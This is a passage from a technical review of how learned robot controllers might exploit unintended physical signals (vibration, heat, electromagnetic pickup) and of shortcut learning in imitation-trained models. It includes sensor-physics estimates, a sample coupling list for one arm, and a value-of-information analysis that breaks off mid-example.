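*Intrinsic Sense of Touch for Intuitive Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Iskandar, Albu-Schäffer and Dietrich, 2024) describes how the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used high-resolution force-torque sensors in the joints of its SARA robot to follow a touch across the arm's surface without artificial skin. The robot also used deep learning to recognise symbols and could treat patches of its surface as virtual buttons, according to DLR's *Sense of touch for intuitive human robot interaction*. *Enhancing Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports using the same kind of sensing to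 classify digits.

SARA has unusually good, redundant sensors. In *UniTac*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) did something similar with two unmodified commercial robots. They touched 104 points on a stationary Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in 50 postures, and ten points on a Franka arm in 25. A small four-layer network learned to estimate the coordinates of each touch from the joint angles and torques. Its average error was 7.2 cm on Spot and 8.0 cm on the Franka. Looking up the most similar recordings instead gave errors of 19.4 and 17.2 cm.

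Fu and colleagues tested the network on a fifth of the same data set, so most test touches probably landed on points that were also in the training data, and the error elsewhere could be larger. The system also handles only one touch at a time. Even so, two and a half hours of recording on Spot, and 12 minutes on the Franka, were enough to train it to detect touch with sensors that the manufacturers had fitted for other purposes.

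The network learned from touches that a person had labelled with the right answers, and no reward was involved. The result shows that the coupling exists and that a small network can decode it, but not that a controller trained for a task such as opening doors would learn to extract the same information without labels.

Fu and colleagues also ran the network on a second Spot that had contributed no data, and saw similar accuracy. Whitley and colleagues' evolved pulse circuit, however, failed on every other chip they tried. A channel that runs through a listed sensor can evidently still work on another robot of the same model, so testing a controller on one is a poor way to detect such a channel.

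### When more information makes a robot worse

In imitation learning, a controller learns from recorded demonstrations instead of a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to match the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. The robot never executes the network's commands during training.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network that sees the dashboard can match the driver by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light is off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light is on.

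They reproduced the effect in simulation, using standard tasks such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a one-legged hopper and playing Atari games. One set of networks received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. The comparison networks received random noise instead or, for the games, no extra input. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison networks approached the demonstrator's reward. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action matched unseen demonstrations better than the comparison network but played worse.

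de Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier study of simulated driving in a video game. A network that received the car's past positions matched held-out recordings better than one that did not. But it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and collided about twice as often (6.5 times against 3.4), though with a wide spread.

The brake light and the previous action are ordinary signals, but a robot's commands also leave physical traces. Motors warm up, draw current and make the frame hum. If one of these effects leaks into a sensor, it could mislead the controller as the brake light did. No experiment described here tests this. The results do show that a high score on unseen recordings does not rule out this kind of error, because the misleading signal is in those recordings too.

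### Shortcuts in general-purpose robots

Recent work concerns larger systems called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, train it on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations from their own robot. When the demonstrations always pair a task with some irrelevant feature, the model may use that feature to select actions, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

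Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example closest to the body sensors in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*. They fine-tuned π₀, a widely used model, to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The robot had cameras and the usual readings of its own pose. It succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, but when they moved the table to 72 cm or 90 cm, it failed all 30 trials at each height. When they shifted the pose readings to cancel the change in height, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials at each of the new heights.

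The cameras saw the same scene before and after the correction, so the pose readings caused the failure. The table had never moved during training, so the hand's height reliably indicated its distance from the table. When Zhao and colleagues removed the pose input, the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. Wider-angle wrist cameras raised the 90 cm result to 29 of 30. The designers had listed pose as an input, but they presumably did not intend the robot to use it to find the table.

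Most other experiments use a crossed design. Researchers train a robot on task A only in setting A and task B only in setting B, then ask for task A in setting B. A robot that relies on the setting instead of the instruction will do task B. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, ran this test with π₀ on a real arm, using camera position as the setting. In the crossed condition, its success rate was 0.2 and its degree of shortcut learning, a score for how far it performed the wrong task, was 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera positions, the success rate rose to 0.75 and the shortcut score fell to zero.

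Xing and colleagues also work out how strongly a data set ties the irrelevant feature v to the relevant one u. Their measure is the normalised mutual information, which is 0 when u and v are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large collections of data that share no tasks and no camera positions,

normalised information = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy in bits, of u and v within each collection. With one task and one camera position per collection, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common camera positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the measure drops to a third. Variety only helps if it is independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues went from two camera positions to ten but gave each task a position of its own, the crossed success rate of one model fell to zero.

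How a robot uses camera position depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same simulated demonstrations, with a different camera position for each of two tasks. π₀ succeeded in 70% of trials when the camera positions matched training and in none when they were swapped, where it attempted the wrong task 99% of the time. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded in 62% and 10%, so the two models look similar by success rate alone. But SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task. Although its performance clearly depended on the camera position, it was not using that position to choose between tasks.

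The next experiment used a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In the demonstrations, the cup's colour corresponded to the correct side. In a harder version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup belonged on the left. SmolVLA-V1 is the same design built on an older vision-language network.

| Cue in the demonstrations | Model | Success, cue as trained | Success, cue crossed | Attempted the wrong side, cue crossed |
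|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials of a single trained network, so the intermediate values are rough, but the last row is hard to attribute to chance. Tests using only the familiar arrangement would not have revealed that the robot ignored its instructions. Gerigk and colleagues also found a training method that removed most of this behaviour, but a simple classifier could still recover the task from the network's visual features afterwards. Finding a cue inside a network therefore does not show that the network acts on it.

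Other groups also report robots relying on visual cues that merely accompanied a task in training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports zero success and a shortcut score of 0.73 in simulation when camera positions were paired with different tasks than in training. The paper's own training method raised success to 0.58 and lowered the shortcut score to 0.05. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book off a shelf sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. A white background had accompanied the sideways pulls in training. With that background present, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling sideways and dropping the upper book.

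The cue can also be a word in the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which the objects that a model called GR00T-N1.6 had to reach were rearranged. The model moved toward the correct object 100% of the time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour (chance was 50%). It had apparently learned to move down whenever the instruction contained the word "red".

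### Would reward training do the same?

All the shortcut experiments above trained on demonstrations, so they provide limited evidence about robots that train on reward. A controller that brakes only when the brake light is on would crash during reinforcement learning and lose reward. De Haan and colleagues used reward to correct such shortcuts. They trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried different subsets on the task itself, and used the total reward to choose between them. For the hill-climbing car and the hopper, this method identified the right inputs within tens of attempts.

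Reward does not discourage a controller from using a cue that stays reliable throughout training. If the dock is always next to the pump, a robot that brakes when it senses vibration loses no reward. A controller's own habits can also make a cue reliable. Once a delivery robot has settled on one route, the second doorway always comes just before the goal, so counting doorways works as well as looking for the goal. The count can fail when a blocked corridor forces the robot onto another route. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) uses the term policy confounding for cases where reinforcement-learning agents exploit correlations between reward and observations that hold only along their usual paths. He argues that the advantage function, which is common in such training, weakens the effect. It scores an action by how much better it does than the controller's average from the same state, and so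 gives less weight to habitual actions.

Suau's work is the closest evidence here about reward-trained systems, and it supports the general mechanism. However, it concerns correlations that an agent's own behaviour produces among its observations, not unintended signals from the building.

### How much training happens on real hardware

A signal in the building can shape a controller only if it is present during training. This rules out most of the walking robots, including those of Lee and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, whose controllers were trained entirely in simulation. In 2021 Kumar and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning directly on real robots had been limited to very simple set-ups, because anything harder required unsafe exploration and too many attempts. Training on real robots has very likely become more common in the five years since, but none of the 2025 and 2026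 studies above includes a figure for it.

Recorded demonstrations contain whatever the robot's sensors picked up, including drift and interference. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has more than a million episodes, according to Xing and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues recorded 300 episodes, about five hours, for each simple task, and 10,000 episodes, about 80 hours, for harder work such as folding shirts.

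This could create a kind of shortcut that the shortcut studies have not explored. Suppose a team records one task every morning, when the motors are cold, and another every afternoon, when they are warm. If a force reading drifts with temperature, it identifies the task, as the blue towel did. This is conjecture, but it requires only cross-sensitivity and a normal recording schedule. The risk depends on the model's inputs. Many general-purpose models receive only camera images and joint positions, which heat and vibration can affect in few ways. The growing use of force and torque readings adds more.

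The best place to look for a real successor to the evolved radio would be a robot whose controller is a physical network, such as an analogue chip. Some "neuromorphic" chips, which are modelled loosely on nerve cells, are digital, so the label alone is not enough. The robots in the studies above all use conventional neural networks. The latest physical controller in the evidence so far is Garvie and colleagues' transistor array of 2020, which evolved with a simulated robot and so had little to gain from signals in the room. An analogue controller that learned on the robot it controlled would be a much better test.

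### The missing case

The work reviewed here, which covers walking, touch and shortcuts, documents no robot that was trained on reward and found to use ambient vibration, temperature or electromagnetic pickup without its designers' knowledge. This is limited evidence that no such robot exists, because the review did not search specifically for those three signals. Fault reports and industrial case studies would be natural places to look, and may well contain a case.

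The gap may exist because such robots are rare. Simulation and digital processors both exclude most ambient signals, and cameras and encoders are usually easier to use for the task than a faint hum. Lee and colleagues could not train a controller with reward alone to infer even the terrain from joint readings, although terrain matters greatly for walking and strongly affects those readings.

The other explanation is that nobody tests for it. The crossed experiments vary what a person can see or read, such as camera positions, backgrounds, colours and words. Xing and colleagues leave shortcuts through body sensors and touch to future work. Zhao and colleagues found their shortcut, in an input that most such robots have, because they moved the table. If a robot that relied on a nearby pump failed in a new building, its engineers might retrain it on new data and never learn why.

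The two explanations probably apply to different robots. Rarity is more convincing for walking robots trained in simulation. Lack of testing seems the better explanation for robots trained on real recordings that include force, torque or acceleration. Those recordings contain the information, Fu and colleagues' results show that extracting it can take little effort, and these models have been shown to use irrelevant cues when the data allow it.

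## Listing the physical couplings of a given robot

To test whether a robot relies on heat or vibration, an engineer needs to know which of its readings they can alter. The engineer can list these couplings by working out how vibration, temperature, electromagnetic fields, supply voltage and late data would change each sensor's reading and affect the computing hardware. Each entry needs a mechanism and a size, preferably in the sensor's own units. "The gyroscope responds to vibration" is too vague to be useful, since it is true of every gyroscope. If the entry says "Vibration of 2 g shifts the gyroscope by 0.02 degrees per second" (g being the acceleration of gravity), the engineer can compare that shift with the sensor's noise and the task's rotation speeds.

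Datasheets give only some of these sizes. To find the rest, an engineer can hold the robot still with its controller off, switch on one pump, motor or transmitter at a time, and log every reading. Security researchers have also published many useful measurements from disturbing sensors on purpose. They tend to use loud speakers and strong transmitters at close range, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a robot normally encounters.

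### Vibration and sound

The motion sensors in most robots are micromachined chips, known as MEMS, which contain a tiny silicon mass on springs. In an accelerometer, acceleration displaces the mass. A gyroscope, which measures rotation speed, keeps its mass vibrating in one direction. When the chip rotates, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways, with an acceleration of twice the rotation speed times the speed of the mass. The chip measures the displacement electrically and outputs a motion reading, whatever caused the displacement.

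Sound or vibration can displace the mass too. *Banshee* (2026), which concerns the gyroscopes that stabilise drone cameras, uses the standard model of a mass on a spring that an outside force drives back and forth. For a force F and a mass m, the size of the movement is

displacement = (F/m) / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (ω₀ω/Q)²)

where ω is 2π times the frequency of the force, ω₀ is the same for the frequency at which the mass naturally vibrates, and Q is larger the more slowly a vibration dies away. When ω equals ω₀, the mass moves Q times as far as it would under a steady force of the same strength. A sound that is harmless at most frequencies can therefore have a large effect in a narrow band.

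Manufacturers do not always publish the frequencies at which a gyroscope resonates. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues placed a speaker 10 cm above 15 models of gyroscope and played pure tones from 100 Hz to 30 kHz. Seven models resonated, most of them near 20 or 27 kHz, at or above the limit of human hearing, and one near 8 kHz. The tones increased the spread of readings from a motionless chip by up to 31 times, although in three of the models only one of the three axes responded noticeably.

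Accelerometers resonate at lower frequencies, typically a few kilohertz. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues studied how sound can corrupt accelerometer output. They found the resonances of 20 models from five manufacturers and got false readings from 15, according to eeNews Europe's *Easily tricked MEMS are security threat says university*.

These effects also occur when the chip is inside a product. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) tested 25 devices with motion sensors and found that sound affected 23. One small self-balancing robot reacted to a speaker 7.8 metres away. Another, whose accelerometer resonated at just over 5 kHz, reacted at up to 1.2 metres. They used a 50-watt amplifier and often a horn to direct the sound, a setup few workplaces would aim at a robot. But ultrasonic plastic welders commonly run at 20 kHz, and one of Son and colleagues' gyroscopes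 responded between 19.7 and 20.4 kHz, so a welder in the same cell as a robot belongs on the list.

### How sampling turns fast vibration into slow movement

A 20 kHz signal would matter little if it reached the controller at 20 kHz, because no robot moves that fast. But a controller sees only samples, often 100 or 200 per second. If a vibration has frequency F and the sensor takes F_s samples per second, one can write

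F = n · F_s + ε

where n is the whole number that makes ε as small as possible. The samples are then identical to those of a slow vibration at frequency ε. Engineers call this aliasing.

If a cooling fan shakes a robot at 203 Hz and the gyroscope delivers 100 samples per second, the vibration completes 2.03 cycles between samples. The two whole cycles don't change the readings, so each sample differs from the last by only 0.03 of a cycle. The readings go through one full cycle in about 33 samples, or a third of a second. They show an apparent sway at 3 Hz (203 = 2 × 100 + 3), which is well within the range of movements that a controller has to deal with. If the fan slows by 1%, to about 201 Hz, the apparent sway drops to about 1 Hz. The gyroscope therefore gives a rather good measure of fan speed, which often follows how hard the electronics are working.

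Drift in the sampling clock also shifts the apparent frequency, by n times the change in F_s and in the opposite direction. Tu and colleagues calculate that with a 20 kHz tone and 200 samples per second, a drift of 0.01 Hz in the sampling rate shifts the apparent frequency by 1 Hz. For the fan, where n is 2, the same drift would shift it by 0.02 Hz. Tu and colleagues also tracked a phone's gyroscope for three hours and found that its sampling rate wandered by about 0.05%. The rate tended to fall as the phone ran, which they suggest was due to warming. If so, a constant ultrasonic tone could make a gyroscope's output vary with the chip's temperature.

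None of this requires an attacker. In *TinySense*, Yu, Tran and colleagues (2025) mounted a small sensor board on a palm-sized drone and read its gyroscope 100 times a second. The gyroscope was accurate when they moved it by hand but unexpectedly noisy in flight, even after they applied a digital low-pass filter. They suspected that vibration from the propellers was aliasing. When they switched on the chip's own anti-aliasing filter, with a cutoff of 42 Hz, the noise fell considerably. This alone does not prove their explanation, because a low-pass filter reduces most kinds of noise. The earlier filter's failure supports it, though, because a filter applied after sampling cannot separate aliased vibration from real slow movement.

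An accelerometer can pick up low-frequency vibration without aliasing. *GAIROSCOPE* (2022) lists an earlier system that varied the speed of a PC's fans and read the vibration with an accelerometer 2 metres away, at frequencies below 500 Hz and a rate of 1 bit per second. At that rate, a robot could learn in one second whether a conveyor is running, since that is one bit of information.

### Steady shifts from vibration

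All gyroscope chips respond slightly to acceleration because their moving parts are never perfectly symmetrical. *Gyro Mechanical Performance* (2011), an article by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, gives errors of 0.015 to 0.1 degrees per second per g of acceleration for several high-performance models, and 0.3 or more for very cheap ones. Gravity can therefore make a gyroscope read 0.1 degrees per second too high when its axis points up and the same amount too low when it points down, which makes it a crude tilt sensor.

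The same article describes vibration rectification, where a shift grows with the square of the acceleration. Squaring removes the minus signs, so vibration in both directions pushes the reading the same way. One of the listed models has a coefficient of 0.005 degrees per second per g², so 2 g of steady vibration shifts it by

0.005 × 2² = 0.02 degrees per second

and adds 1.2 degrees of false rotation in a minute. Another model's coefficient is fifty times smaller. Accelerometers have the same fault, and Analog Devices' *Vibration Rectification in MEMS Accelerometers* calls it an important specification for high-performance parts. *Siren Song (2025)* describes a similar effect with a different cause: at an accelerometer's resonant frequency, sound can overwhelm an inadequate amplifier and produce a constant false acceleration.

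A learned controller could easily use such a shift, because it appears as a slowly changing number whose size depends on how strongly something nearby is shaking. Reading it requires no fast sampling or frequency analysis. The response also varies with frequency. Analog Devices shows one gyroscope whose sensitivity to acceleration changes by a factor of 12 between 0 and 100 Hz, and says that datasheets almost never contain this information.

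### Temperature

Inexpensive gyroscopes give a small false reading when they are still, and this offset changes as they warm up. Manufacturers build in a thermometer so that software can correct it. The correction is incomplete because the offset at a given temperature also depends on whether the chip reached it by heating or cooling. Analog Devices cycled one uncorrected gyroscope between −45 and 130 °C and found a difference of about 0.2 degrees per second when it returned to 25 °C. A robot's sensors go through a much narrower temperature range and would show a smaller difference, but their readings at room temperature still depend slightly on whether they have recently been hot. Some motion chips also send their temperature in the same block of data as their motion readings, so a designer who passes the whole block to the network unintentionally gives the controller the temperature too.

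Textbook material properties give a first estimate of how much temperature affects a strain-gauge force sensor. A full-range load might stretch a gauge by 0.1%, which raises its resistance by about 0.2%, or 0.7 ohms in a 350-ohm gauge. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per °C, so if the copper wires leading to the gauge have a total resistance of 1 ohm, warming them by 20 °C adds 0.078 ohms. That shifts the force reading by 11% of the sensor's range, even with nothing touching it. Good designs avoid most of this by connecting four gauges in a bridge, so that changes common to all four cancel. The cancellation fails when one side of the sensor is warmer than the other, as may happen next to a motor. The figure to enter is the remaining drift, which the manufacturer usually states as a percentage of full range per degree.

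Motors also have copper windings, which gain about 23% in resistance when they warm by 60 °C. At a fixed voltage, a motor pushing against a stop then draws 19% less current and produces 19% less torque. Most robot arms regulate the current instead, so the extra resistance appears as a higher voltage, which some controllers receive as an input. Heat also weakens the magnets, by roughly 0.1% per degree for the common neodymium type, so an arm that infers torque from current will overestimate it by about 4% once the magnets are 40 °C warmer. Kumar and colleagues simulated motors whose strength varied by more than this.

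### Electromagnetic pickup

A changing current in one wire induces a voltage in any nearby loop of wire, equal to the area of the loop times the rate at which the magnetic field through it changes. Motor drives switch their voltage on and off thousands of times a second, so the field changes quickly. Suppose the current in a cable jumps by 5 amps in a microsecond, and a sensor's wiring forms a loop of 10 square centimetres at a distance of 5 cm. The field changes by 20 microtesla and induces 20 millivolts in the loop, about twice the full-range signal of a typical strain-gauge bridge. The actual voltage is usually lower, because the current's return wire normally runs alongside and cancels most of the field. The spike is also very short, and an opposite one follows when the current falls.

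Amplifiers can turn fast pickup of this kind into a slow error. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, describe the output of a real amplifier as

output = α₁v + α₂v² + …

where v is the input, α₁ is the intended amplification and α₂ is a small unwanted one. If a radio wave adds a · cos(2πft) to the input, its square averages a²/2, so the output shifts by α₂a²/2 for as long as the wave lasts. The shift grows as the wave gets stronger. A sensor cable that happens to act as an aerial, like the copper tracks on Layzell's board, can in this way deliver a slow reading that rises as the robot nears a transmitter. Analogue-to-digital converters and power converters have similar non-linearities.

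Yan and colleagues mainly studied the reverse process, in which electronics leak their internal signals. With no radio wave applied, they did not detect the low-frequency test signals in the emissions of any of the four types of component they examined, between 0 and 2 GHz, even with probes right next to the parts. An engineer can therefore give low priority to slow analogue signals that leak by radio from one circuit to another, and more attention to motor drives and transmitters.

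Magnetometers, which many mobile robots use as compasses, respond directly to currents. A long straight wire carrying 10 amps produces a field of 20 microtesla at a distance of 10 cm. The horizontal part of the Earth's field is also about 20 microtesla in much of Europe, so the compass could be wrong by 45 degrees. If the return wire runs 5 mm from the first, the stray field drops to about 1 microtesla and the error to about 3 degrees. In both cases the error follows the motor current, so it indicates how hard the robot is working.

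A Hall-effect sensor is a chip that produces a voltage proportional to the magnetic field. Some robot fingertips have these chips beneath a soft skin containing small magnets, which move when something presses the skin. Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026), in *Phantom Force*, pressed calibration weights onto a commercial fingertip of this type while a radio source operated less than 1 cm away. The sensor reported 9.2 times the true force on average. The abstract gives the error in direction as 65 degrees, but the average in the results table corresponds to 56 degrees. With the radio source on, a classifier that had identified the weights with about 95% precision got none of them right.

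The ninefold figure is an average with a standard deviation of 8.9, so the force reading varied enormously and no single correction factor would describe it. Kong and colleagues also chose the frequency that affected this sensor, call the work preliminary and report no measurements at greater distances. The experiment shows that the coupling exists and can be very strong, but it provides little evidence of how a Wi-Fi router across the room would affect the sensor.

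Weaker magnetic effects on such a fingertip are more likely in daily use. The magnets might produce a field of a few thousand microtesla at the chip, while the Earth's field is about 50. Turning the hand over reverses the Earth's contribution, which changes the reading by up to 100 microtesla, or a few per cent of the magnets' field. Unless the design subtracts this contribution, the fingertip's readings also depend slightly on the hand's orientation relative to the Earth's field. A nearby steel bench or magnetic clamp would also affect the readings.

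### What a robot's own movements give away

A robot's motors also produce vibration, sound and radio noise, and two experiments with the same small desktop arm show how much information these carry. In *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022), Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja placed an antenna near the base of the arm, which has three stepper motors. Nearly all of the useful signal lay between 10 and 500 kHz. A simple linear classifier identified single movements from the radio noise with at least 96% accuracy, and was more accurate on whole sequences, such as picking up a package and placing it elsewhere. The accuracy on sequences may be inflated, because the researchers created some of those recordings by slightly altering others, and an original could have been in the training set while its altered copy was in the test set.

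Sound recordings revealed less about the arm's movements. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, Shah and colleagues recorded the arm with a smartphone from 30 cm to 1 metre away. They identified about 75% of single movements and a little over 60% of whole sequences.

Both experiments used a receiver chosen for the purpose and a classifier trained on labelled data. A force sensor or gyroscope would pick up far less of the same noise. A controller also seldom needs the noise from its own motors, since it already has the joint angles and often its previous commands. Noise from a neighbouring machine is more useful. If two arms share a workbench and the first always moves away just before a part becomes available, the second arm's controller can use vibration or electrical noise from the first arm's motors to time its reach.

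### Computing hardware, supply voltage and timing

Ordinary chip logic can serve as a thermometer because its speed changes with temperature. An inverter is a gate that outputs 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. When an odd number of inverters are connected in a ring, the output never settles and keeps switching at a rate that depends on how quickly each gate responds. Heat slows the gates by making charge move less easily through the silicon, but it also speeds them up by lowering the voltage a transistor needs to switch on.

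*Exploiting nonlinear oscillator dynamics for on-chip thermal sensing* (Aparicio-Téllez, Garcia-Bosque and colleagues, 2026) compares such thermometers on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that Thompson used. On older chips, with features of 65 to 90 nanometres, a ring's frequency changes by about 0.1% per degree. On 28-nanometre chips the two effects nearly cancel, and the frequency of conventional designs changes by only 0.008 to 0.014% per degree.

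Their own sensors measure how often the output is 1 instead of how fast it switches. Gates take slightly different times to rise and to fall, and for a plain ring of N inverters

share of time at 1 ≈ ½ + (t_fall − t_rise) / (2N(t_fall + t_rise))

Temperature changes the two times by different amounts, so it changes the share. Aparicio-Téllez and colleagues used more complicated rings, whose feedback amplifies the difference. They sampled the output a million times a second and counted the ones. Three logic cells were enough for a thermometer with a sensitivity of 0.013% per degree. Eleven cells gave a sensitivity of 0.020% per degree and a typical error of 1.23 °C between −20 and 80 °C. An array of these sensors could also show which region of the chip was hot when the researchers switched on heaters made of single logic cells.

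They had no theory to predict which arrangement of gates would respond best to heat, so they generated arrangements at random and kept ones that worked. Artificial evolution searches in much the same way and could presumably find a thermometer if the fitness score favoured one. But the sensitivity, 0.1% per degree, is small compared with the differences between chips. Whitley and colleagues measured a 6% spread between four copies of one chip, which is equivalent to a 60 °C change in temperature. A circuit that measured temperature by its own speed would need to be recalibrated if it were moved to another chip.

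On an ordinary clocked processor, these variations reach the controller only if the program measures time, for instance by recording how long each step took and passing that number to the controller.

A gate's speed also depends on its supply voltage, which varies with motor current when motors and electronics share a battery. If the battery and shared wiring have a combined resistance of 0.1 ohms, a motor that draws 10 amps lowers the voltage by 1 volt, or about 4% on a 24-volt robot. Regulators shield most digital parts from this dip, but it may appear in the reading of an analogue sensor that runs directly from the shared supply, where it indicates that a motor is working hard.

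The error caused by a delay is easy to calculate. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames, in which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 17 mm. If one frame is lost, the latest picture shows the hand 17 mm behind where the missing frame would have shown it. If software calculates a joint's speed by assuming 10 milliseconds between position readings, a 12-millisecond gap makes it overstate the speed by 20%.

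Network traffic can cause such delays. A full-size message of 1,500 bytes takes 0.12 milliseconds to cross a 100-megabit link. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time including waiting is

0.12 ms / (1 − load)

where the load is the fraction of the link's capacity in use. At half load this is 0.24 milliseconds, and at 95% it is 2.4. A busy link can therefore use up a quarter of a 10-millisecond control cycle, and a controller that receives the age of its data could tell when other machines are sending.

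### A sample list for one arm

The table below covers an imaginary robot arm that takes parts from a conveyor and presses them into a fixture. It has joint encoders, motor-current readings, a strain-gauge force sensor and a gyroscope at the wrist, a Hall-effect fingertip and a camera. Its controller runs on an ordinary processor. An ultrasonic welder stands next to the fixture, where a radio tag reader checks each part. Sizes without a named source are the estimates worked out above, and measurements should replace them for a real arm.

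| Quantity | Entry point | Size | Could it correlate with the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor vibration | Gyroscope, through aliasing | 203 Hz appears as 3 Hz at 100 samples per second; strength unknown until measured | Yes, if the belt runs only when a part is coming |
| Conveyor vibration | Gyroscope, through rectification | 0.0001 to 0.005 °/s per g² in models that Analog Devices lists | Yes, for the same reason |
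| Welder at 20 kHz | Gyroscope, through resonance | Up to 31 times normal noise with Son and colleagues' speaker at 10 cm | Yes, if it fires at a fixed stage of the job |
| Tilt of the wrist | Gyroscope | 0.015 to 0.1 °/s per g; 0.3 or more in cheap parts | Yes, but the encoders already give the tilt |
| Motor heat | Wrist force sensor | Up to 11% of range for 20 °C with poor wiring; far less with a good bridge | Yes: it follows workload and time since start-up |
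| Motor heat | Torque inferred from current | About 4% too high for magnets 40 °C warmer | Yes, as above |
| Tag reader's radio signal | Fingertip | 9.2 times the true force with Kong and colleagues' source under 1 cm away; unknown at normal distances | Yes, if it transmits only when a part is in place |
| Earth's magnetic field | Fingertip | Up to 100 µT when the hand turns over | Yes, but the encoders already give the hand's direction |
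| Motor load | Sensors on the shared supply | 1 V dip on 24 V for 10 A | Yes: heavier parts need more current |
| Network traffic | Age of camera frames | 0.24 ms per message at half load, 2.4 ms at 95% | Yes, if other machines report each part as it arrives |
| Processor temperature | Speed of logic gates | 0.008 to 0.11% per °C in the chips that Aparicio-Téllez and colleagues compare | Possibly, but the clock blocks it unless the program reports timing |

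## Estimating whether training could use a coupling

Most couplings on an engineer's list will be harmless. A coupling is worth learning only if it carries information about the reward that the specified inputs do not. An engineer can often determine this with a diagram and a page of arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether a given training run would find the signal, because that also depends on how much memory the controller has, how long it trains and what else would raise its score.

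### Value of information

A signal's value of information is the difference it makes to the best achievable score:

value of information = best expected reward with the signal − best expected reward without it

"Best" refers to the best of all controllers that could work from those inputs. The value is never negative, because a controller can always ignore a signal. (Real training can still do worse with an extra input, as de Haan and colleagues found.)

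Everitt, Carey and colleagues use value of information to predict what trained systems will do in *Agent Incentives* (2021). In one of their examples, a program predicts applicants' grades for a university. If race has positive value of information, the program will use it once it has access, which an unanticipated correlation between race and a listed input can provide. Similarly, a force sensor that also responds to heat gives a robot access to temperature.

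Their test uses a causal influence diagram, in which each quantity is a point and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The controller's action and the reward are both points, and an arrow runs to the action from everything the controller observes. To test a signal, the engineer adds an arrow from it to the action, then checks whether the signal could still help to predict the reward, given the action and everything else the controller observes. If it could not, the signal and the reward are "d-separated", and the signal is useless to the controller however strong the effects in the diagram are.

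Two points are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. A path may follow arrows in either direction, and a known quantity in the middle of it usually blocks it. For example, if the encoders give the exact tilt of the wrist, a gyroscope's tilt error adds nothing to a prediction of whether the arm will drop a part.

The rule reverses where two arrows meet at a shared effect. Motor heat and contact force both change a strain gauge's reading but may otherwise be unrelated. They become related once the controller has the reading, because a hotter motor then implies a smaller force for the same reading. Motor temperature can therefore be useful to a controller even if it has no correlation with the task. An engineer who checked only for such correlations would wrongly rule it out.

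Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, this test rules out every signal that can be identified as worthless from the diagram alone. Any signal it doesn't rule out would have value in some system with the same diagram, though perhaps not in this robot. The test doesn't measure how much a signal is worth. It also depends on a correct diagram, so if the engineer omits a coupling, the test may rule out a signal that training could use.

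The action must also be able to affect the reward in question, as the earlier preprint *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) states. If an arm's score includes a bonus for another machine's output, that machine's hum may predict the bonus very well, but the hum is useless to the arm if the arm cannot influence the other machine.

A controller's behaviour may change with a quantity that has no value of information. Suppose a camera shows exactly when a part has arrived on a conveyor. Knowing whether the conveyor is running would not help the controller further, but any good controller will behave differently when somebody stops the conveyor, because parts stop arriving. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to the quantity, by whatever route its effects reach the controller.

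### A worked example: the vibrating feeder

A robot arm has to pick up a part that is equally likely to be in the left or right bin. The quantities its specified inputs are meant to measure give no clue to which bin holds the part. The arm gets a reward of 1 if its first reach is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The left bin's feeder vibrates at 50 Hz when it is loaded, and the arm's accelerometer, fitted to measure the arm's own motion, picks up this vibration with an amplitude A of 0.01 m/s². The sensor's noise is ten times larger, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m/s². The noise is white, meaning the error in each reading is independent of the errors in the others, and the sensor takes 1,000 readings a second.

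In the diagram, the part's location affects both the vibration and the reward. The controller doesn't observe the location, so nothing blocks the path from the accelerometer to the reward. Without the vibration, the best expected reward is 0.5.

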